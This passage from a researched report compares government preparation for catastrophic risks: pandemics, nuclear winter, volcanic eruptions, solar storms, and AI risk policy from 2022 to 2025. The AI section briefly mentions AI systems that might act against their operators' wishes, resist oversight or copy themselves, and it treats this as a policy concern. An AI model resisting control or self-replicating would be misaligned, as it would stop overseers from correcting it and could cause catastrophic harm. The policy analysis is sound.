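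International aid was much smaller. According to Think Global Health, donors gave $6.5 billion for pandemic preparedness in poorer countries from 1990 to 2021, about $200 million a year. The World Bank had estimated that those countries needed at least $3.4 billion a year.

### What preparation achieved in 2020

On 26 February 2020 Trump told reporters that a study had rated the United States the best prepared country for an epidemic. That study, the Global Health Security Index, published four months earlier, had given it 83.5 out of 100, the highest score of any country.

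The index was a poor guide to what followed. The CDC's first test for the virus was faulty, and for weeks officials could not tell where the disease was spreading. Hospitals ran short of masks. The national stockpile had handed out about 85 million high-quality masks during the 2009 pandemic and never replaced most of them. Its budget was meant to cover everything from nuclear attack to influenza, and its strategic plan mentioned anthrax nearly 50 times and emerging infectious diseases 15 times.

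Sharfstein and Lurie blame the failure on the false assumption that ordinary public health departments could carry out the emergency plans. Departments had held many exercises, but often lacked staff, modern computer systems and a way to reach people who distrusted them. This explains much of the failure, but not all of it. A better-funded health department would still have had to work with political leaders who disagreed about masks, closures and the seriousness of the disease.

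Vaccines were the main success of pandemic preparedness. Research on SARS had shown scientists which part of a coronavirus a vaccine should target. Fear of influenza had encouraged work on messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which give cells temporary instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. Scientists can redesign these vaccines within days once they know a virus's genetic sequence. The 2006 law that created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) let the US government sign contracts for several vaccines at once.

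Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration announced in May 2020, used these powers on a large scale. Companies normally wait for trial results before they build factories, but the government paid them to start production during the trials and accepted the loss if a vaccine failed. It had committed about $18 billion by the end of the year. Pfizer took no federal money for development but had an advance order worth almost $2 billion. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence.

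As with the Manhattan Project, the government could mobilise quickly because scientists had already shown that the technology was feasible. Warp Speed was easier than most preparedness work in one respect, because a few large companies could deliver a vaccine under contract, while testing and contact tracing depended on thousands of local offices.

### South Korea, Taiwan and Canada

South Korea confirmed its first case of Covid-19 at almost the same time as the United States but responded much faster. In 2015 a traveller had brought MERS, another dangerous coronavirus, from the Middle East. It infected 186 people in South Korea, mostly in hospitals, and killed 38. The government then gave its disease agency more authority and passed laws that allowed emergency use of new tests and better contact tracing. On 27 January 2020, when the country had only four confirmed cases, officials asked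 companies to develop a Covid-19 test. They approved the first one a week later.

Taiwan suffered badly from SARS in 2003 and set up a national command centre the following year. On 31 December 2019 it began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan, the Chinese city where the new disease had appeared.

Canada is a partial counterexample to the argument that experience teaches governments to prepare. SARS killed 44 people there and led the government to create a national health agency. Yet by 2020 Canada had thrown away about two million expired masks without replacing them, and its once-famous system for detecting foreign outbreaks had almost stopped issuing alerts. The figures below are approximate and use official death counts.

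| | Earlier outbreak | Covid-19 deaths per million by end of 2020 | By end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, 2003 | 0.3 | 650 |
| South Korea | MERS, 2015 | 18 | 620 |
| Canada | SARS, 2003 | 410 | 1,300 |
| United States | No large outbreak of either | 1,060 | 3,300 |

South Korea and Taiwan could also control their borders easily, and many people there were already used to wearing masks. Government spending could not have created these advantages. But South Korea approved tests quickly as a direct result of a legal change after MERS. An unused law costs almost nothing to keep, whereas Canada's masks expired and its detection system needed staff.

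### The $65 billion plan

In September 2021 Biden's science adviser, Eric Lander, presented a plan costing $65.3 billion over seven to ten years and compared it to the Apollo programme. The largest part, $24.2 billion, was for vaccines, with the goal of having one ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The plan also covered treatments, tests, early warning and safer laboratories.

The administration wanted at least $15 billion of this immediately, in a large spending bill that Democrats could pass without Republican votes. The version the House passed in November had about $10 billion for public health and preparedness. That bill failed in the Senate, and the smaller law that replaced it in August 2022 left this money out. Biden had meanwhile asked for $88 billion over five years, which he reduced in 2023 to $20 billion for the health agencies, but Congress funded neither request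 (Healio, 2024).

BARDA's regular budget, including BioShield purchases, rose from about $1.3 billion in 2020 to $1.8 billion in 2026. The stockpile's regular budget rose from $705 million to $750 million over the same period, which was a cut after inflation, even though the pandemic had emptied its shelves.

In July 2026, US federal health-security agencies published an estimate that they needed $53.3 billion over the next three years, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*. Flat budgets would give them about $20 billion. The estimate reflects the agencies' professional judgement and does not commit the president to seek the money. The United States had recently faced a hantavirus outbreak, and Ebola was spreading in Africa.

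### New offices and research cuts

The US government has repeatedly set up and dismantled a White House team for pandemics. Obama's National Security Council created one after the Ebola outbreak. In 2018 Trump's adviser John Bolton merged it into a division that also handled weapons of mass destruction. Critics called this a serious loss, while former officials said the work had continued. Biden restored the team in 2021.

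In December 2022 Congress tried to make the arrangement permanent by passing a law that created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The office opened the next summer under Paul Friedrichs, a retired general. The law prevented the president from abolishing the office but did not require him to use it, and in 2025 the second Trump administration left it with no permanent director and almost no staff.

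The administration also turned against mRNA vaccine technology, which Warp Speed had helped to prove. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, ended 22 BARDA mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. His department had already cancelled a contract with Moderna for an mRNA vaccine against bird flu.

Congress has been more protective of health funding than the administration. Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, reports that Trump sought to cut tens of billions of dollars from the NIH, the CDC and other health agencies, and that Congress rejected the plan in the 2026 budget. In October 2026 Faust expected Congress to reject a similar plan for 2027. But the administration can still withhold money that Congress has approved, and in September lawmakers and campaigners were demanding the release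 of such funds for global health.

### The WHO and the Pandemic Agreement

Trump gave notice in 2020 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization (WHO), accusing it of mishandling the outbreak and favouring China. Biden cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. Trump ordered it again on his first day back in office, and the United States formally left in January 2026. It had been the organisation's largest government donor, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth.

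The World Bank set up the Pandemic Fund in 2022 to give poorer countries steadier funding for preparedness. The World Bank and the WHO estimated that preparedness needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international finance. The fund awarded $885 million in its first two rounds, in 2023 and 2024. The fund depends on voluntary pledges, so it doesn't protect preparedness from the budget problems of donor governments.

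The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. The agreement is legally binding on countries that join it, but it gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. In its most important exchange, countries that find new pathogens would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them, and would donate at least half of that share.

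Poorer countries had good reasons to want this in writing. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. During Covid-19 rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, and COVAX, the international scheme for sharing them, could not compete. Benedick had heard a similar complaint from poorer countries during the ozone talks, and the Montreal Protocol gave those countries money and extra time to comply.

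The members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and no country can sign the agreement until they adopt the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. In May 2026 the negotiators missed their first deadline and received another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes rival proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories and legally binding contracts, but they differ on where samples and data should be kept, who may use them, and when a company begins to owe something in return. More than 80 countries had asked for standard contracts in the annex itself, so that manufacturers could not negotiate weaker terms later.

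The September round ended without consensus, although Ramakrishnan (2026) found in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that delegates were moving closer on some points. In November the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou joined the leadership of the talks. On 13 November the WHO said in *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) that members still aimed to finish by May 2027, more than seven years after the start of the pandemic.

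### Why Covid-19 did not bring lasting money

Political polarisation is the most common explanation, but it cannot fully explain the failure of the 2021 plan. Congress passed the 2002 bioterrorism law almost unanimously, and *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes cooperation between the parties over the following 16 years. During Covid-19, masks, school closures and vaccines became marks of party loyalty. However, Democrats controlled both houses in 2021 and could have passed the plan alone, but they gave priority to other spending when they had to shrink the bill. Preparedness budgets had also declined for years while both parties supported them.

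Distrust better explains why some politicians turned against existing programmes. Officials responding to a pandemic, unlike those building a space telescope, may have to restrict the public by closing schools and businesses or requiring vaccination. People who resented those restrictions often came to distrust the agencies that also ran laboratories and bought vaccines. More than 20 state legislatures reduced their health departments' emergency powers. Distrust had less influence on the 2021 plan, which focused on technology and imposed no restrictions.

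Many people were also tired of the subject. Lander presented his plan while Covid-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, and by 2022 voters and politicians wanted to return to normal life. Fatigue is consistent with this timing and with experiments suggesting that voters reward relief more than prevention. But researchers can hardly measure it separately from distrust or competition with other issues.

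The fiscal argument has some merit. The Manhattan Institute (2024) estimates that the response to Covid-19 raised federal debt by roughly 10 per cent of GDP, and by 2022 high inflation had made many lawmakers wary of new spending. A 2023 debt-limit deal cancelled about $27 billion in unspent pandemic money. Even so, $65.3 billion was under 2 per cent of what Congress had approved for Covid-19 relief, and the country could have afforded it. The emergency spending may have done more harm by making it look as if Congress had already paid to fix the problem. One relief law provided more than $130 billion to hospitals and other health providers, but the money was temporary.

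Experience abroad suggests that American politics was only part of the cause. In 2021 the European Union set up a new health emergency authority with a planned budget of €6 billion over six years. This was far more than the EU had spent before, but only about a tenth of the American plan. The Pandemic Fund fell well short of its estimated need in 2023 and 2024, while Biden was still president and the United States was one of its main donors. Governments with very different politics were much more willing to pay for vaccines during the emergency than for protection against the next one.

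## Nuclear winter, large volcanic eruptions and solar storms

Pandemics have at least brought bursts of emergency money, but the threat of nuclear winter or a very large volcanic eruption has not, although either could cause famine far from where it started by dimming the sunlight that crops need. Governments neglected solar storms, which can black out power grids, for almost as long, but American grid operators must now by law prepare for them.

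### Smoke after a nuclear war

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that might follow a nuclear war. Bombs set cities on fire, and the soot in the smoke absorbs sunlight. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but a very intense fire can push it into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, where it can stay for years while the ground below gets colder and drier.

Governments had studied the blast and fallout from nuclear weapons for decades before anyone looked closely at the smoke from the fires they would start. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much smoke burning forests and cities would produce. In December 1983 Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first estimate of how much this smoke would cool the climate. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war between the United States and the Soviet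 Union produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, and temperatures in the middle of the northern continents fell to about −23°C. Critics pointed out that the study's simple model left out the seasons and the heat that oceans carry to the land. Most later models in the 1980s showed less cooling, but still enough to ruin harvests.

One of the government's own weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, had reached a similar result. Its internal study from August 1983, published in *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (Burr, 2024), found that a war with about 6,300 warheads could cool continental areas by up to 30°C. The defence secretary's adviser on nuclear weapons said that his department and scientists in general "ought to be a bit chagrined" at having missed the effects of smoke.

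### The Pentagon's answer

Congress held hearings and ordered the Defense Department to report on what nuclear winter meant for policy. The department reported in 1985 that the theory only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which was already American policy. It also warned against assuming that fear of a nuclear winter would deter the Soviet Union.

Sagan estimated that a nuclear winter became possible somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, and argued for cutting the world's arsenals below that level at a time when the two superpowers had about 60,000 between them. Other proposals included an agreement not to target cities, which neither side could have verified. Even an accurate threshold could be dangerous, according to GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), because a country might attack with slightly fewer warheads and hope that its victim would not dare to retaliate.

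Officials defended the existing policy by saying the science was too uncertain, but they spent very little on reducing the uncertainty. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation together provided $3.5 million for research in 1985 and $5.5 million in 1986. The scientists and officials who planned the programme had offered options of up to $14 million for 1986 and had considered as much as $50 million in new money over five years. Observing a single large fire from the air could cost $1 million. The planners also wanted a full-time manager, but the White House instead set up a committee that could not move money between agencies. When GAO described the rejected funding options in a draft, the White House science office asked for them to be deleted, and GAO refused.

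Research on nuclear winter almost stopped after the Cold War. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) attributes this mainly to the belief that a large nuclear war had become unlikely. It adds that nobody had found a practical policy response, and that Sagan's campaigning gave officials an excuse to treat the science as politics. The belief that war had become unlikely fits the timing after 1991, but it doesn't explain the small budgets of 1985 and 1986, when fear of nuclear war was high.

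### Reagan and Gorbachev

President Ronald Reagan took nuclear winter seriously. In February 1985 he recalled that the Tambora eruption in what is now Indonesia had cooled the Earth and caused famine, and asked what a full nuclear exchange would do. But he and Sagan drew different policy conclusions from the danger. Reagan used it to justify his planned missile defences, which Sagan opposed.

Most of the evidence on whether nuclear winter influenced Mikhail Gorbachev is retrospective. In a Retro Report documentary, the physicist Frank von Hippel said that Gorbachev had testified that nuclear winter increased his concern about the arms race. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, also considers fear of nuclear disaster an important motive for disarmament among the leaders who took power with Gorbachev in 1985, though this fear had other sources, including Chernobyl. In late 1984, the CIA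 judged that Soviet research on nuclear winter copied Western work and was unlikely to affect high-level policy, but Gorbachev had not yet taken office, so this is weak evidence about him.

Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that the prospect of nuclear winter had much influence on arms cuts. The first big agreement, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, supports this finding. It removed a whole class of weapons but left both countries with tens of thousands of warheads, far above Sagan's threshold. The prospect of nuclear winter may have made Gorbachev keener to negotiate, but the negotiators were not trying to make a nuclear winter impossible.

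### The quarrel over soot

Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007 with studies of a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. Brian Toon, Alan Robock and their colleagues estimated that about 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere, cooling the world by about 1.25°C and reducing rain and snow by a tenth.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires in a similar war and found almost no effect on the climate. Only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, roughly a twenty-fifth of the earlier figure. But when they put 5 million tonnes into the stratosphere in their model, they got as much as 2°C of cooling. The two groups therefore largely agree about what soot does in the stratosphere but disagree about how much gets there, which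 depends on how much there is to burn and whether separate fires merge into a firestorm. Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos fire, modelled on an American suburb, was not typical of a dense South Asian city.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists' conclusions tend to follow their employers' interests, with universities finding a severe danger and weapons laboratories playing it down. Livermore, a weapons laboratory, doesn't fit this pattern well. Its 1983 study found drastic cooling, and in 2020 its scientists estimated that an India–Pakistan war would affect the climate more than Los Alamos had found, though for less time than Robock's group expected.

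Congress ordered a new review in a defence law for 2021, but the resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not settle the dispute. The committee did no modelling and gave no probability of a nuclear winter. It set out four scenarios for others to model, using 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, because many older studies had assumed far larger arsenals than now exist. Its main recommendation was that research groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. The National Academies called the list of recommendations "daunting" but did not rank them, which makes it easier for agencies to act on none of them. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

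Estimating the overall danger requires both the chance of a large war and the chance that it would cause a severe nuclear winter. Toby Ord put the first at 5 per cent in a century. There is no agreed figure for the second. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a full-scale American–Russian war could kill more than 5 billion people, but that assumes the higher estimates of soot.

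### Large volcanic eruptions

A large eruption can also reduce the sunlight reaching the ground, mainly by releasing sulphur gases that form tiny droplets in the stratosphere. These droplets reflect sunlight for a year or more. Volcanologists measure an eruption's magnitude by the mass of material it throws out, and each step up means ten times as much. Magnitude 7 is about 100 billion tonnes. The last eruption of roughly that size was Tambora in 1815, which killed perhaps 60,000 to 100,000 people in the region and led to failed harvests in Europe and North America the next year.

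Lara Mani, a global risk specialist quoted by the University of Cambridge, puts the chance of a magnitude-7 eruption in the next hundred years at one in six, or about one eruption every 550 years. The estimate comes from sulphur in polar ice, which records eruptions that geologists may have missed on the ground. Counts based on volcanic deposits usually give one or two eruptions per thousand years, or a 10 to 18 per cent chance per century, so there is little dispute over the likelihood.

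The harm is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how much sulphur the volcano releases and how well food markets cope. Mike Cassidy, a volcanologist at the University of Birmingham, notes that the world now has eight times as many people as when Tambora erupted, and more than forty times the trade. Trade can move food to where harvests have failed, but governments often ban exports when they fear shortages. World cereal stocks would last less than four months.

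Many volcanoes lack adequate monitoring. Cassidy and Mani reported in 2022 that only about a quarter of eruptions since 1950 had been monitored with even one instrument, such as a seismometer. Monitoring works when governments pay for it. In 1991 American and Philippine scientists forecast the eruption of Pinatubo in time for evacuations that saved at least 5,000 lives. In 2019 Congress authorised $55 million over five years for a national early-warning system for volcanoes. Like the 2005 asteroid law, the act set a goal but left the funding to later budgets. The US Geological Survey's whole volcano programme received between $30 million and $40 million a year in the early 2020s.

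### Volcanoes and asteroids compared

Cassidy and Mani called the January 2022 eruption near Tonga the volcanic equivalent of a near miss by an asteroid, according to Nautilus' *Are We Ready for the Next Massive Volcano?*. The eruption was 10 to 100 times smaller than the one they expect this century. They also suggest research on manipulating the magma under volcanoes. In *Risk of volcano catastrophe 'a roll of the dice,' say experts* (2022), Mani says this may seem inconceivable, but so did deflecting asteroids until NASA set up an office for planetary defence.

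In any given year, a magnitude-7 volcanic eruption is about 36 times as likely as an impact by an asteroid over 140 metres wide, and about 1,000 times as likely as an impact by one over a kilometre wide. But a kilometre-wide asteroid would do far more damage than the eruption, so one way to compare the two risks is to calculate how many people an eruption would have to kill for the expected losses to be equal.

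| | Expected deaths a year from asteroids over 1 km | Deaths per eruption that would match it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the asteroid search | 3,700 | 2 million |
| Today | 200 | 110,000 |

An eruption that killed the same share of today's population as Tambora did would kill between 480,000 and 800,000 people. The expected loss is roughly 900 to 1,500 deaths a year, which is several times the remaining expected loss from large asteroids but less than the expected loss that first justified searching for them. The search for large asteroids was therefore reasonable, and volcanoes now look like the more neglected problem. This comparison excludes smaller asteroids, which most recent funding is meant to find.

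NASA spent almost $300 million on planetary defence in 2024, seven to ten times the US Geological Survey's volcano budget. The gap in world spending is smaller, because Japan, Italy and other countries pay to monitor their own volcanoes. Expected loss also doesn't show what more money would achieve. Finding an asteroid years before impact makes it possible to deflect it, while nobody can yet stop an eruption. Better monitoring would mostly save people living near the volcano. Protecting everyone else from hunger would require food reserves and agreements to keep trade open.

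### Solar storms and the power grid

The Sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of magnetised gas. If the cloud hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field creates a weak voltage along the ground. This voltage drives an almost steady current through long power lines and into transformers designed for alternating current. The transformers overheat and destabilise the voltage of the whole grid, which can then collapse.

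In September 1859 the strongest solar storm on record gave telegraph operators electric shocks, and some found they could send messages with their batteries disconnected. There was no power grid to damage then, but in March 1989 a weaker storm shut down Quebec's in about 90 seconds and left 6 million people without electricity for about nine hours.

Estimates of the chance of another solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 range from under 2 per cent to about 12 per cent per decade, because the record contains so few extreme storms. The likely damage is also disputed. Presenters at a 2008 National Research Council workshop said that a severe storm could destroy hundreds of large transformers and cost the United States $1–2 trillion in the first year. In 2012 the industry body that writes grid standards concluded that the voltage would probably collapse before most transformers burned out,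 in which case the blackout would last hours or days instead of months.

Congress originally paid more attention to the threat of a nuclear attack on electrical systems than to solar storms. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), with a slow part that resembles a solar storm and a very fast part that can damage electronics. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Congress created a commission on the danger in 2000. In its 2004 and 2008 reports, the commission recommended protecting the most important transformers and control systems. In 2010 the House passed a bill to give the federal energy regulator emergency powers to deal with such threats, but the Senate never voted on it. Sceptics doubted that an enemy with a nuclear missile would use it this way, since it would invite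 the same retaliation as bombing a city.

The regulator acted on solar storms anyway. Congress passed a law making grid standards mandatory after a huge blackout in 2003, which was caused by overgrown trees and faulty software. In 2013 the regulator used that law to order standards for solar storms. Operators must now have procedures for the hours after a warning, such as postponing maintenance and keeping more generating capacity ready. Every five years, they must also assess their networks against a storm expected about once a century, which creates an electric field of 8 volts per kilometre in the far north and a weaker one further south.

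On a hypothetical 200-kilometre line, 8 volts per kilometre adds up to 1,600 volts. If the circuit has a resistance of 5 ohms, 320 amperes will flow, or about 107 in each of the line's three conductors. That exceeds the 75 amperes above which the standard requires the owner to check the transformers for overheating. An operator whose network fails the assessment has a year to write a plan. Under the plan, it must change procedures within two years and install any new equipment within four.

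Forecasting has improved too. The Obama administration published a space-weather strategy in 2015, the first Trump administration revised it in 2019, and the PROSWIFT Act of 2020 divided the work among NASA, the weather agency NOAA and others. NOAA has since spent several hundred million dollars on a new satellite, launched in September 2025, that watches for storms from a point between the Earth and the Sun. In May 2024 the strongest storm in about twenty years disrupted satellite guidance for tractors, but the American grid kept working.

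This is only a partial success. Critics think the standard's once-a-century storm is too mild, and it is weaker than some estimates of the 1859 solar storm. No comparable federal standard protects the civilian grid against the fast part of an electromagnetic pulse.

### What was missing

| | Agency responsible | Affordable remedy | Enemy | Recent reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | None with control of the money | Research only | Yes | None |
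| Large eruptions | For local monitoring, not world food supply | Monitoring, but not large food reserves | No | Tonga, 2022 |
| Solar storms | Energy regulator and NOAA | Yes | No | Quebec, 1989; storm of May 2024 |
| Asteroids | NASA | Yes | No | Chelyabinsk, 2013 |

Asteroids have no enemy behind them, yet NASA has a well-funded programme to find them, so the lack of an enemy cannot by itself explain why governments neglect other threats. Having an enemy does not guarantee action either. Nuclear winter has been neglected even though it would follow a war with an enemy. The EMP commission could name several enemies who might attack with an electromagnetic pulse, but the binding rules for grid operators address solar storms instead.

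The lack of a reminder explains more, but it does not explain why governments have done more about asteroids than about volcanoes. The Chelyabinsk meteor and the Tonga eruption were both small warnings of something much worse, and the eruption was deadlier. Only deep cuts in nuclear arsenals could have fully removed the risk of nuclear winter, but they needed Soviet agreement and the Pentagon did not want them. Cost cannot explain why volcanoes are poorly monitored, however, because the instruments are cheap compared with a space telescope.

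Having an agency responsible for the threat is the explanation that best fits all four cases. The energy regulator could order companies to prepare and let them recover the cost from customers, and NASA had staff whose job was to request more money for asteroid work. The Geological Survey watches American volcanoes, but many of the most dangerous volcanoes are in Indonesia and other countries with less to spend, and no agency anywhere is responsible for feeding the world after an eruption. However, funding may partly create responsibility, since NASA opened its planetary defence office in 2016, after the asteroid budget had already grown tenfold.

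## Government action on AI risk, 2022–2025

No government had an agency responsible for catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, Britain and the United States had each announced such an agency, called an AI safety institute, and 28 countries and the European Union (EU) had agreed that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. By the end of 2025, a new American president had revoked the main federal rules, both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names, and the EU and two American states had passed binding laws.

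### Misuse and loss of control

Officials heard about two main dangers. Someone might misuse AI, for example to make a biological weapon, or people might be unable to stop an AI system that acted against their wishes. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, described both in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* in October 2023. He placed a complete loss of control among the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people not to lose sleep over it, but argued that leaders should act because the consequences would be so serious. Rabi had reasoned in much the same way about the atomic bomb in 1939.

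Experts could not give Sunak a reliable probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which researchers gave a median 5 per cent chance, and a mean of 14.4 per cent, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Estimates depended heavily on the question's wording. When the question set no time limit, one group gave a median 5 per cent chance of any such outcome, while another gave 10 per cent for one caused by people's inability to control AI, although the first question includes the second. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while forecasters with good records on other questions gave 0.38 per cent.

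*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. This may explain some of their disagreement about existential risk, though people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about safety.

Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting them and calculating their orbits. The danger from AI is harder to estimate because there is no record of past catastrophes, and the systems that might cause one may not exist yet. The engineer Lionel Tarassenko, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), warned that extrapolation often does no better than chance, which is a reason to doubt confident predictions of safety as well as of catastrophe.

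The asteroid threat also has no commercial value, whereas governments want the industry that might cause an AI disaster. In the same speech, Sunak compared AI to the industrial revolution and said Britain would not "rush to regulate".

### A window without a disaster

ChatGPT drew public attention to AI without causing a catastrophe. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Critics such as the researcher Timnit Gebru objected to the letter's focus on long-term risk, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no particular policy,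 which made it much easier to sign than the call for a pause.

The AI producers were warning about their own product, whereas DuPont had dismissed the first warnings about CFCs. Sunak gave their warning as a reason to take the danger seriously. He had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement appeared. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.

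Leicht (2024) writes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that groups worried about advanced AI saw a policy window opening and worked hard to use it. These groups had few finished proposals, so governments mostly adapted their existing plans. The EU had been debating a general AI law since 2021. Britain had announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023, largely to help the country build and adopt its own AI models. By October, Sunak was presenting it as the world's largest investment in AI safety.

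The same advances strengthened the argument for developing AI faster, because a model capable enough to be dangerous is also valuable. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, several weeks before ChatGPT came out.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both agreed to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" but created no duties. China was not among the governments listed in the next day's statement on testing AI models, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

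The summit led to an international scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI, and to further meetings. At the one in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and several governments agreed to link their safety institutes.

Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests models before and after release. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The American institute opened within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that sets technical standards. According to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the American institute's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50 per cent. The paper also found no mention of AI risk in the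 US government's National Preparedness Report.

### The Biden order and the EU AI Act

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and how it performed in tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or copying itself.

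Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take less than 12 days to train a model at the 10²⁶-operation limit.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mainly required companies to share information, much as the convention on early notification adopted after Chernobyl required of states. It did not let the government block a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the companies' reports quarterly and extending them to plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The department never finalised the rule.

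The EU's AI Act went further. The European Commission's 2021 draft covered particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, but had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament added some in 2023. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with self-regulation that November, partly to protect European start-ups, but negotiators reached a deal in December and the law took effect in August 2024.

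The AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until a year later.

### Reversals

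California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it judged models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. Leicht notes that many opponents kept fighting the bill after its sponsors made substantial concessions.

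President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (The White House, 2025). Three weeks later, at the summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, though one of Britain's complaints was that it did not address national security enough.

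Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that same week. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would set up a team on criminal misuse. The technology secretary insisted that the institute's work would not change. This seems largely true, since the institute still lists research on controlling AI systems that resist oversight.

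The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw its core mission continuing under a new name, while Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) partly supports both views. It kept voluntary testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but did not mention loss of control. It also gave the centre the new task of opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation.

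In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, and its rules for AI built into regulated products by up to a year. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

### What survived

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, leaving states free to regulate AI. After vetoing SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. It omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and new liability for harm.

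On 11 December Trump signed an order that, according to Taft's *Executive Order 14148*, was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with a single national framework. It created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. A president cannot repeal a state law, however, and about a week later New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

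| Measure | Main effect on developers | Position at the end of 2025 |
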